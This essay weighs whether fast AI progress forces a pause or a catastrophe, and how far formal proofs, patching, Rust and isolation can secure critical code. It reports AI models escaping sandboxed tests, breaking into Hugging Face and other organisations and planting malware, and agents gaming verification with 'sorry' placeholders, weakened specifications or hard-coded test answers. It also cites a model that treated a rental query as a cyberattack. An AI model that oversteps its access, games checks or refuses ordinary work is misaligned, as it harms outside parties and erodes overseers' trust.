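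AI companies hope to deal with this partly by having models help supervise other models, which researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, two models debate in front of a human judge. Years ago Irving hired Beth Barnes, now at METR, to try the idea with people arguing about physics problems. One winning strategy for the dishonest debater was to give an argument so long and complicated that nobody, including the honest debater, could find its mistake. The dishonest debater could then tell the judge that the opponent would have pointed out any flaw. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

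Good behaviour in one area may also fail to carry over to another. Around 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions without saying racist things. After the team taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. Reed objected that today's far more capable models would surely carry the good behaviour over. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but had recently asked one of Anthropic's newest models about a rental contract, and it treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

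These examples show that training can fail in unfamiliar conditions, though they don't show that it will fail for superintelligence. Amodei has long been more hopeful. Irving says the two of them debated this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Nobody can settle the question by looking at current models alone. Reed also notes that failures of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, matter more than failures to make a model more capable. Developers who end up with a weak model can try again, but they may not get a second chance after a serious alignment failure.

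METR's review of Anthropic's safety evidence supports part of Irving's case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July 2026 models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve, and METR's other work suggests that this is happening almost twice as fast as before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among the limitations of its analysis that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale.

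### How a pause could come about

Companies could slow down by choice, and to a small extent they have. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In November, Anthropic went further by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Six weeks is about 4% to 6% of the two to three years that Irving expects to have left, so it is hard to call this a marked slowdown.

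Companies may not do much more alone. Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Irving thinks that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could be enough to slow development, but says the company heads only want to slow down if the others do too.

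In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is easier to endorse than a demand to stop now.

The most detailed proposal for a law is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The US law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed at which AI can improve AI, and pace development at the frontier. The speed limit might mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might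 build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it seems possible to build AI safely.

The proposals have drawn criticism from people who otherwise agree on little. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar worry about Amodei's September essay from the opposite political side. Karpf wants regulation but questions whether an industry should police itself, especially when the company making the proposal is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. With opponents on several sides, a strong law looks possible but far from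 assured.

Irving describes three levels of government action. At the lowest, any government can work on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats without a pause and without waiting for anyone else. Verified software would fit here. At the next level, a government could order a temporary pause of at least a few months when a company was about to train a very dangerous model. Developers could use that time for safety work and perhaps switch to safer training methods that are two to ten times slower. At the highest level, several countries would agree by treaty to slow down together. Irving wants governments to try all three and would start slowing development now.

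Irving expects the economy to grow during an AI pause because businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have. He therefore rejects the common objection that a pause would wreck an economy that depends on AI progress. Even if all new training stopped, Irving thinks people would keep finding better uses for current models for ten years, though stronger models would certainly be useful too.

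A treaty would take the most agreement, and even its supporters don't think it likely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues designed Plan A, in which countries regulate their own AI companies and check on one another. Rodriguez and Cox report that the designers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The United States and China have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is far from a joint slowdown.

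The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. In a summary by Wiblin, Ord argues that people doubt a treaty is possible because they assume AI's dangers will stay abstract, whereas gradual progress would make them visible. He would prefer a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to end it, to a pause, after which development resumes automatically. But his argument works best when progress is gradual. If AI goes from useful to dangerous in a year, the public may have little time to become alarmed and governments may have little time to negotiate, so a pause could be harder to arrange when it is most valuable.

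A disaster might produce agreement faster. This year's incidents led two companies to slow some training, and a larger one could bring about a treaty, which years of essays have failed to do. But nobody can choose the size of the disaster. A small one might change nothing, and one large enough to bring the major powers together might already be a catastrophe. Even if a pause came before a catastrophe, it might not prevent one. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead.

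### What else could happen

If alignment succeeds, fast progress could continue without either a pause or a loss of control. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Irving thinks the companies' current mixture of methods could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. Alignment alone would not prevent misuse, because an AI that faithfully follows instructions is dangerous when its user is a terrorist. Amodei's hope therefore also depends on safeguards and on other developers taking similar care.

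Progress might also slow by itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers saw the large companies' reliance on language models as a dead end. Progress since then has given little support to that view, but even Irving, who expects superintelligence soon, takes a delay seriously enough to allow 10 to 20 years. A slowdown would be an exception to the choice between a pause and a catastrophe only if AI became capable enough to threaten critical code and then stopped improving before a catastrophe occurred.

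Defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI built carelessly or used maliciously. Irving predicts that, if superintelligence turns out well, future software will mostly have no bugs. If proofs remove those bugs, then verified software will have arrived in time. If ordinary testing and patching are enough, the world could avoid both a pause and a catastrophe without verified software. Which of these is more plausible depends on how well AI attacks and defends real code.

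The remaining possibility is that AI does serious harm from which people can recover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, but doesn't forecast this outcome. A few years of costly break-ins, bank failures and regional blackouts would be miserable but wouldn't meet the definition of catastrophe. Authoritarian lock-in is harder to classify, since it could be permanent and terrible while leaving some humans firmly in control. If the definition excludes it, a pause and a catastrophe look less like the only possible outcomes.

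So rapid progress would make a catastrophe more likely and give people more reason to pause, but it would not force either outcome. Somebody would still have to decide to pause, and competition gives each company and country a reason not to. Catastrophe would not be certain without a pause, either. Even Barnett and Scher, who are among the most pessimistic people on this question, speak of a high likelihood.

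The evidence suggests that the earlier example's invented 20% chance of fast, unpaused progress may be too low. Suppose the chance of fast progress is 50%, a little below Legg's estimate for minimal AGI. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that countries will not agree to slow down, the lowest figure that fits the Plan A estimate. The chance of fast, unpaused progress is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%, which doubles the estimated benefit of preparing verified software. This result is rough, because AGI might not overwhelm defenders and companies might slow down without a treaty. It also keeps the invented 10% chance that attacks on software would then cause a catastrophe, for which there is much less evidence than for fast progress.

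## Is proof the only way to trust code that AI can attack?

The risk of a catastrophic software attack depends on how well AI can break software and how well people can protect it without proofs. Some of the best public evidence concerns OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Security researchers have searched its code for decades, so when AI finds a flaw there, many skilled people have usually missed it.

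### What AI has found in widely used software

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, has found flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in three security releases in a row. Fort, who works for AISLE, reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that its AI system found three of the four flaws disclosed in September 2025, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and another might have been remotely exploitable. OpenSSL's official list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, also credits AISLE's researchers with a January flaw. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists eight newer flaws from November, all of low severity, two of which also affect a version from 2015.

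In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix critical software before attackers had a similar model. The launch page for *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

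The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mythos had flagged another 6,202 in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the announcement contained "an essential truth" but distrusts much of what surrounded it. He points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, about as capable as Mythos. AISLE had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier later complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures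 without releasing the details. If he is right that Mythos is nothing special, the situation is more worrying, because keeping one model away from criminals achieves very little.

### What AI has broken into

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work. Within hours of entering the utility's office network, it identified a system that connects the office to the industrial controls, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude tried to log in to that system and failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

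AI mainly made the attacker faster. Dragos concludes that the attack relied on familiar weaknesses and reports that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself. The company sells security for industrial systems, so it has little reason to play down the danger.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of test machines that were meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were trying to pass a very difficult cybersecurity test. They got online through flaws in shared internal software, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took some private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company didn't connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

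Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models entering the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they were offline and in a simulation, which was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

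More cases followed in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent invented identities to plant malicious software and another broke into a real website. The European Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

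Verified software would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. OpenAI's models needed coding flaws to get out, and proofs can remove such flaws. Claude got into the outside organisations by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, and a proof that login software works correctly doesn't stop anyone from choosing a weak password.

### Why attackers may have the advantage

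Galois bases its case for proof on an asymmetry: attackers need to find only one good bug, while defenders need to find all of them. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers fix 95. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. Fixing 99 of the flaws would reduce it to 10%, which sounds much better. But a power company runs many programs. If it has 50, with one unfixed flaw in each, the chance that the attacker finds a way into at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

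Finding a flaw also does not protect people who never install the fix. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that many connected devices have no security team to update them, and that some cannot be updated at all. The software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants tends to be old. Large organisations test each update before installing it, because an update can break the systems they depend on.

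A published patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. Google has found an AI tool that analyses patches and produces attacks from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). A utility that takes three months to install an update may therefore be in more danger after the update comes out than before.

### Why defenders may have the advantage

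Other people, reportedly including the cryptographer Matthew Green, expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Schneier makes a version of this argument in his essays. Once developers fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems. Developers can also search their code for flaws before they release it, and they can usually see source code that attackers cannot. AI should also get better at writing secure code. Schneier expects the next few years to be more dangerous, because exploiting flaws seems easier than fixing them, but he thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage.

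This forecast depends on things that Schneier admits nobody knows, such as whether AI will learn to write reliable patches as easily as it finds flaws and whether customers will install them quickly. Attackers might also learn to manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on.

The asymmetry argument has weaknesses of its own. My invented numbers would be too gloomy if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they would. AISLE and Anthropic independently reported the same OpenSSL flaw 63 days apart, and other teams also found two more of AISLE's five April flaws. A defender who searches first may therefore remove exactly the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would have found. (It also means that a flaw waiting two months for a patch is one that somebody else may find in the meantime.)

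An attacker also often needs more than one flaw. Mythos needed several to take over a Linux machine. If an attacker has a 41% chance of getting through each of three independent layers of defence, the chance of getting through all three is about 7%.

The figures on real attacks support both sides. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google figures showing that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%. But in July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had found. That is encouraging, although the Monterrey attacker did plenty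 of damage with old weaknesses alone.

I find the defenders' case convincing for a web browser, whose developers have money and whose users get updates within days, but much less convincing for a pumping station.

### Patching flaws with AI

Unlike proof, patching can remove any kind of flaw somebody finds, including kinds that no specification mentions. It can also be very fast. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. AISLE's system wrote the fixes that OpenSSL accepted for half of its 20 flaws.

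Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of those reports were recent, but the share of findings fixed was still low about five months into the project, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records. Out of 26,153 findings, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, both less than 2%. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first.

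Companies that own their code have moved faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others, which suggests that rushed patches were breaking systems.

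A program may still contain undiscovered flaws after every known one has been patched. Fort's company says it found six in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. It is good news when one AI model finds no flaws, but the next model might still find some.

Fixing most flaws in open-source software would cost about $1.9 billion by one rough estimate, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. A small chance of enormous costs raises the average across the estimate's scenarios to about $140 billion. The estimate leaves out human reviewers and testing equipment, and it predates Mythos, so it is a poor guide to the exact cost. It still raises the question of who would pay. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and $4 million in donations, which is generous for one company but only about a twentieth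 of the $1.9 billion.

### Rewriting code and testing it harder

Many security flaws come from mistakes with memory. A program written in C can read past the end of a list, or keep using memory it has already freed. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could do either. The Great Refactor, a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress, would use AI to translate important open-source code into Rust.

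OpenSSL's eight November flaws give a small idea of what such a rewrite would achieve. Five involved memory mistakes of the kind Rust is designed to prevent. Rust would have allowed the other three: an endless loop, a way to make a server gradually run out of memory, and an error that let an attacker forge data attached to an encrypted message. A proof could have ruled out the endless loop and the forgery if the specification covered them.

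If AI does the translating, much of the remaining work is checking the result, because a rewrite can introduce new mistakes or drop odd behaviour that other programs depend on. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks in sections they mark as unsafe. Rust is only partly an alternative to proof, because its compiler accepts code outside those sections only when fixed rules guarantee that the code handles memory safely. Programmers therefore get a limited proof each time their code compiles.

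Testing takes less work than rewriting code, and developers can repeat it automatically after every change. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and checks for crashes. It catches many memory mistakes but can miss flaws that need a rare combination of values or that produce a wrong answer without a crash. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a popular video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it.

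### Isolating systems or taking them offline

Isolation leaves flaws in place but limits what an attacker can do with them. In the HACMS trials, the attackers wrecked the camera software but could not get out of its compartment. Isolation protects old and badly written programs without anyone having to understand every line. Its drawbacks are mostly extra engineering and inconvenience, because programs have to share data and every channel between compartments needs careful design.

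OpenAI's test machines were isolated too, but the models got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. So isolation moves much of the trust to the code that separates the compartments and to whatever connects them. On the HACMS helicopter, the verified seL4 kernel separated the compartments. Isolation and proof work well together because a few thousand lines of verified code can contain the failures of millions of unverified lines.

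Disconnecting a system from the internet blocks remote attacks even if its software is full of flaws, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or an infected laptop that a technician plugs in. It also works only if the system is actually disconnected, which was not the case in Anthropic's tests.

The main drawback of disconnecting a system is losing whatever the connection was for. The system that Claude picked out in Monterrey let the utility monitor and control industrial equipment from its office network. Without that link, a utility may need staff at each site, and it will take longer to notice a fault or install an update. Disconnection could be worthwhile for a dam's floodgates, but a payment network or a cloud data centre has to be online to be useful.

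### Which code needs a proof?

The strict premise, that only a proof gives enough reason to trust critical code and that code without one will fail, is too strong. Good patching, Rust and isolation can each make a successful attack much less likely, and combining them may keep a system safe enough to avoid a catastrophe even if some break-ins occur. The combination is also the realistic choice for now for a browser or a large business application, which changes every week and has no complete specification.

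Patching and testing can show that people have looked hard for flaws, but only a proof can show that no flaws of a stated kind remain. Proof matters most where a single flaw would do great damage before anyone could fix it.

Kernels and other software that separates compartments are the clearest case for proof, because a single flaw there can undo the isolation of everything else. Cryptographic libraries are another, because they are fairly small, many of their functions have exact mathematical definitions, and errors such as the OpenSSL forgery can get past both Rust and ordinary tests. New controllers for power stations and water systems also deserve proofs for the parts that handle outside messages, if the operator expects to update the controllers once a year or less.

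Old controllers are harder to protect with verified software because many have no usable specification and some can't run new software. Their owners will have to isolate, disconnect or replace them, and verified software can help only if they replace them.

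## Can AI make proofs about real software cheap and fast enough?

Experts needed years to verify a kernel or a compiler by hand, and these are among the programs that most need proofs. The conditional argument assumes that AI will cut those years to weeks or days before attackers do catastrophic damage. AI already produces proofs quickly for many small programs that come with a specification, but operating systems are much harder.

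### How an AI model produces a proof

A person describes what a program must do, and an AI model turns the description into a draft specification, which the person reads and corrects. The model then writes the code and a proof, and the checker either accepts the proof or returns an error message. After an error, the model revises the code, the proof or both and tries again, until the checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. For example, if the model typed < instead of > in the function that returns the larger of two numbers, it could correct the sign without anyone having to spot the mistake.

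Models also attempt shortcuts that leave the program unproven. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as a reminder to fill it in later. Dafny lets a programmer assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. A model could also weaken the specification until any program satisfies it. Researchers therefore lock the specification and search each answer for known tricks before counting it as a success.

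People still have to decide what the program is for, approve the specification and choose which assumptions about compilers and hardware to accept. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, suggests a shortcut for the specification. A person and an AI write a slow, simple program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always produce the same output.

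People also guide the harder proofs. Claude recently wrote con-leche, a new proof checker for Lean, and proved it consistent, but it worked "under heavy supervision" by an engineer (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

### From single functions to whole projects

The largest test of this process in 2025 was *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and older verification benchmarks, removed any existing code and proofs, and asked nine AI models to supply both. One task was to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification required the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to have the right value.

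Each model had five attempts at most tasks, with the checker's error messages to help it after each failure. The results varied greatly by language:

| Language | Specifications collected | Success rate of best model | At least one of nine models succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

(The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications.) Dafny passes much of the proving to an automatic solver. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), when the solver gets stuck, users mostly have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Verus, a verifier for Rust, also has to handle details of real machines, such as numbers too big to store. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics.

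The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so a company using one model would have done worse. Most solutions were shorter than 100 lines. Of the successes the team sampled and read, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

The same paper reports rapid progress on an easier task, adding the missing hints to 782 existing Dafny programs. The best single model at the time succeeded on 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% about a year later. Several newer models together reached 96%, but that is a less fair comparison with the 2024 result, which came from one model.

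In 2025, models were much better at programming than at proving. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's o3 on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. The model wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed proofs for only 4.9%.

By August 2026, researchers were testing AI on whole software projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 real software repositories into Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. It finished 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight, though it was often still writing when time ran out.

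GPT-5.5 met 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered in a few projects, often because the model had missed a fact that many of the proofs needed. If the failures had fallen at random, it would have finished almost no projects, since a project averages about 63 specifications and 0.87⁶³ is roughly 1 in 6,000. Ye and colleagues found that the finished projects relied on shared libraries of small helper theorems, which made up about three-quarters of the proof text in those projects. Models that got stuck tended to keep working on the same proof when they could have rewritten the code to make the proof easier.

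In five cases, a model replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and met all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original. The simpler code was correct but less efficient, which would be a serious drawback in a program that handles every message on a network, for example.

Success rates fall steeply when AI writes the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) gave their system 687 programming problems in ordinary language and asked for a specification, Rust code and a proof. It succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The best previous published result was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5, though the two systems worked under different conditions. On two sets of problems, 11% to 15% of the programs that passed verification still failed hidden tests, which is a good reason to keep a person reading the specifications. These experiments used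 Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

### What AI has helped to verify

In the largest project on real software in 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude on 123 open-source libraries. The team turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

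Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proof for one compiled program of 18,000 instructions was around 600,000 lines long. It also says Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

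These proofs guarantee much less than full correctness, because a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, but most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM chips.

Zellic, a security company, has begun similar work on x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program from start to exit. Zellic began the project in mid-September and published the result on 30 October. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version, which programmers have heavily optimised for speed. The proof assumes a particular processor and a program that does only one thing at a time.

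Some teams rewrite software in a language built for proofs. At the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a compression library used almost everywhere. De Moura describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran the library's existing tests on it, and proved its main properties. The last step, still in progress when de Moura wrote, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent. The central theorem is short:

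decompress(compress(data)) = data

It holds at every compression level for data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. A program that left all files uncompressed would also satisfy it, so the tests still matter. In April, *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discussed somebody's use of Claude to fuzz the new library. The fuzzing found two bugs in 105 million runs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

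Cryptography is further along, probably because many cryptographic functions have exact definitions. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. According to Microsoft Research's *Scaling cryptographic verification to boost computer security*, engineers write the code in Rust, translate it into Lean and use AI agents to help with the proofs. The work covers SHA-3, a standard function for fingerprinting data, and ML-KEM, which protects encryption keys against future quantum computers. Microsoft already uses verified code from the project in its products.

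Signal Shot, the best-known cryptographic project, is less advanced. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the Lean FRO and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation announced it in April as a challenge to verify the software behind the Signal messaging app. Slides by Tegmark (2026) begin with the protocols, the rules two phones use to agree on keys and exchange messages. Researchers have to prove that those rules are secure against a defined attacker, and then, separately, that Signal's Rust code follows them. Lean FRO (2026) was still calling the project a "public moonshot" in June.

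CPython, which runs almost all Python code and is written largely in C, is the most informative example of a big program that people wrote without proofs in mind. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the original and prove facts about it. A second agent reviewed each function before it counted as finished. By 9 November the agents had finished 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean, and had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems describe the Lean copies, so confidence that they also apply to the C code depends on the tests.

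Few of these projects measured how much time AI saved. Lean FRO reports that verifying the borrow checker for Move, a programming language, took 27 working days with AI and would have taken an estimated five or six months without it. (A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops two pieces of code from interfering with the same data.) By that estimate, AI made the work four to five times faster. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics in one of the company's cryptography papers took one to two times as long as writing the paper. Both figures come from the people who did the work, and neither project had a comparison group.

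### Why software proofs differ from mathematical ones

The speed-up in mathematics looks far larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. According to the blog, AI-written Lean code needs further checks, which nobody had yet done systematically for these papers.

Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, works out what one long OpenAI proof would have cost by hand. A rule of thumb from 2005 allowed 40 hours to formalise a page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook guesses that a research article might need 20 times as much effort, so a 166-page paper would take

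166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 person-hours

or about 66 years for one full-time worker. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison is loose, since it sets hours of human labour against hours on a clock while an unknown number of computers ran. But even if Cook's estimate is 100 times too high, the saving is enormous.

Software proofs have not sped up as dramatically, partly because they are hard for a different reason. A famous theorem usually has a short statement and needs an ingenious proof. In a software proof, most of the steps are dull, such as checking each case or showing that a loop preserves some fact, but the statement is huge because it includes a formal description of the program and the machine that runs it. According to de Moura, a mathematician working with an AI agent proved the Prime Number Theorem, a landmark result about how often primes occur, in 25,000 lines of Lean. Claude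 needed about 24 times as many lines to show that one ordinary program doesn't crash.

Some software proofs are also deep, meaning they need a chain of helper theorems, each depending on the one before. Ye and colleagues found that the other models and settings they tested met 84% of specifications that needed no helpers and 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Mathematicians can often borrow helpers from Mathlib, Lean's library of more than 200,000 theorems, but programmers usually have to build them for each project.

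A proof about software also has to be updated as the software changes, and a browser changes every week. Repairing the seL4 proof after one new feature took about a person-year. AI could do such repairs much faster, but speed matters more here than in mathematics because three days is a long time to hold back an urgent security patch. Ye and colleagues did not test proof maintenance, so there is little evidence about how well AI can keep a large proof up to date.

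### Irving's predictions for the end of 2027

In June 2026 Irving, who thinks superintelligence could be two or three years away, predicted that people would have proofs for Clang and GCC, the two main C compilers, by the end of 2027. Irving also predicted that by then they would have a proof that Linux contains no memory errors and a proof covering one whole chip, and gave each of the three predictions more than an 80% chance.

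One small group has already verified a compiler, CompCert, by hand. De Moura notes that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but they didn't prove it correct, and they hard-coded some answers to pass its tests. GCC and Clang are much bigger, and generations of programmers have tuned them for speed. It might be easier to leave them unchanged and prove after each run that the output matches the input, as Leroy did for one stage of CompCert. That might satisfy Irving's prediction, depending on how one reads it.

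The Linux prediction concerns the kind of property that Claude proved for the 123 libraries, so it is possible to estimate the amount of proof. OpenNET's figures come to about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. If each of Linux's 40 million lines of code becomes five instructions, which is only a guess, the proof would run to

40 million × 5 × 33 = 6.6 billion lines

or about 37 times as much as Claude wrote for Anthropic's project. That is a lot of computing, but a large company could plausibly pay for it. The harder problem is that a kernel does many things at once and works with devices that can write directly to its memory. Zellic's model leaves all of that out. Inside the kernel, Claude has proved that Linux's own copy of zlib follows the published standard, according to OpenNET, but this is a tiny part of the system.

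The chip looks easiest to verify. Chip designers have used proofs for parts such as arithmetic units for decades, because they can't patch a chip after selling it. A small, simple chip would presumably be enough.

With 13 months left, an 80% chance seems reasonable for the chip but too high for Linux. Irving's forecast would look more plausible if AI kept improving at its recent pace. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the leading models in the summer, and others have already overtaken them.

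### What would it cost to verify Linux?

seL4 cost roughly $400 per line of code. At the same rate, verifying Linux by hand would cost

$400 × 40 million = $16 billion

This cost falls to $160 million if AI makes proofs 100 times cheaper, and to $16 million if it makes them 1,000 times cheaper. A single large company could afford either.

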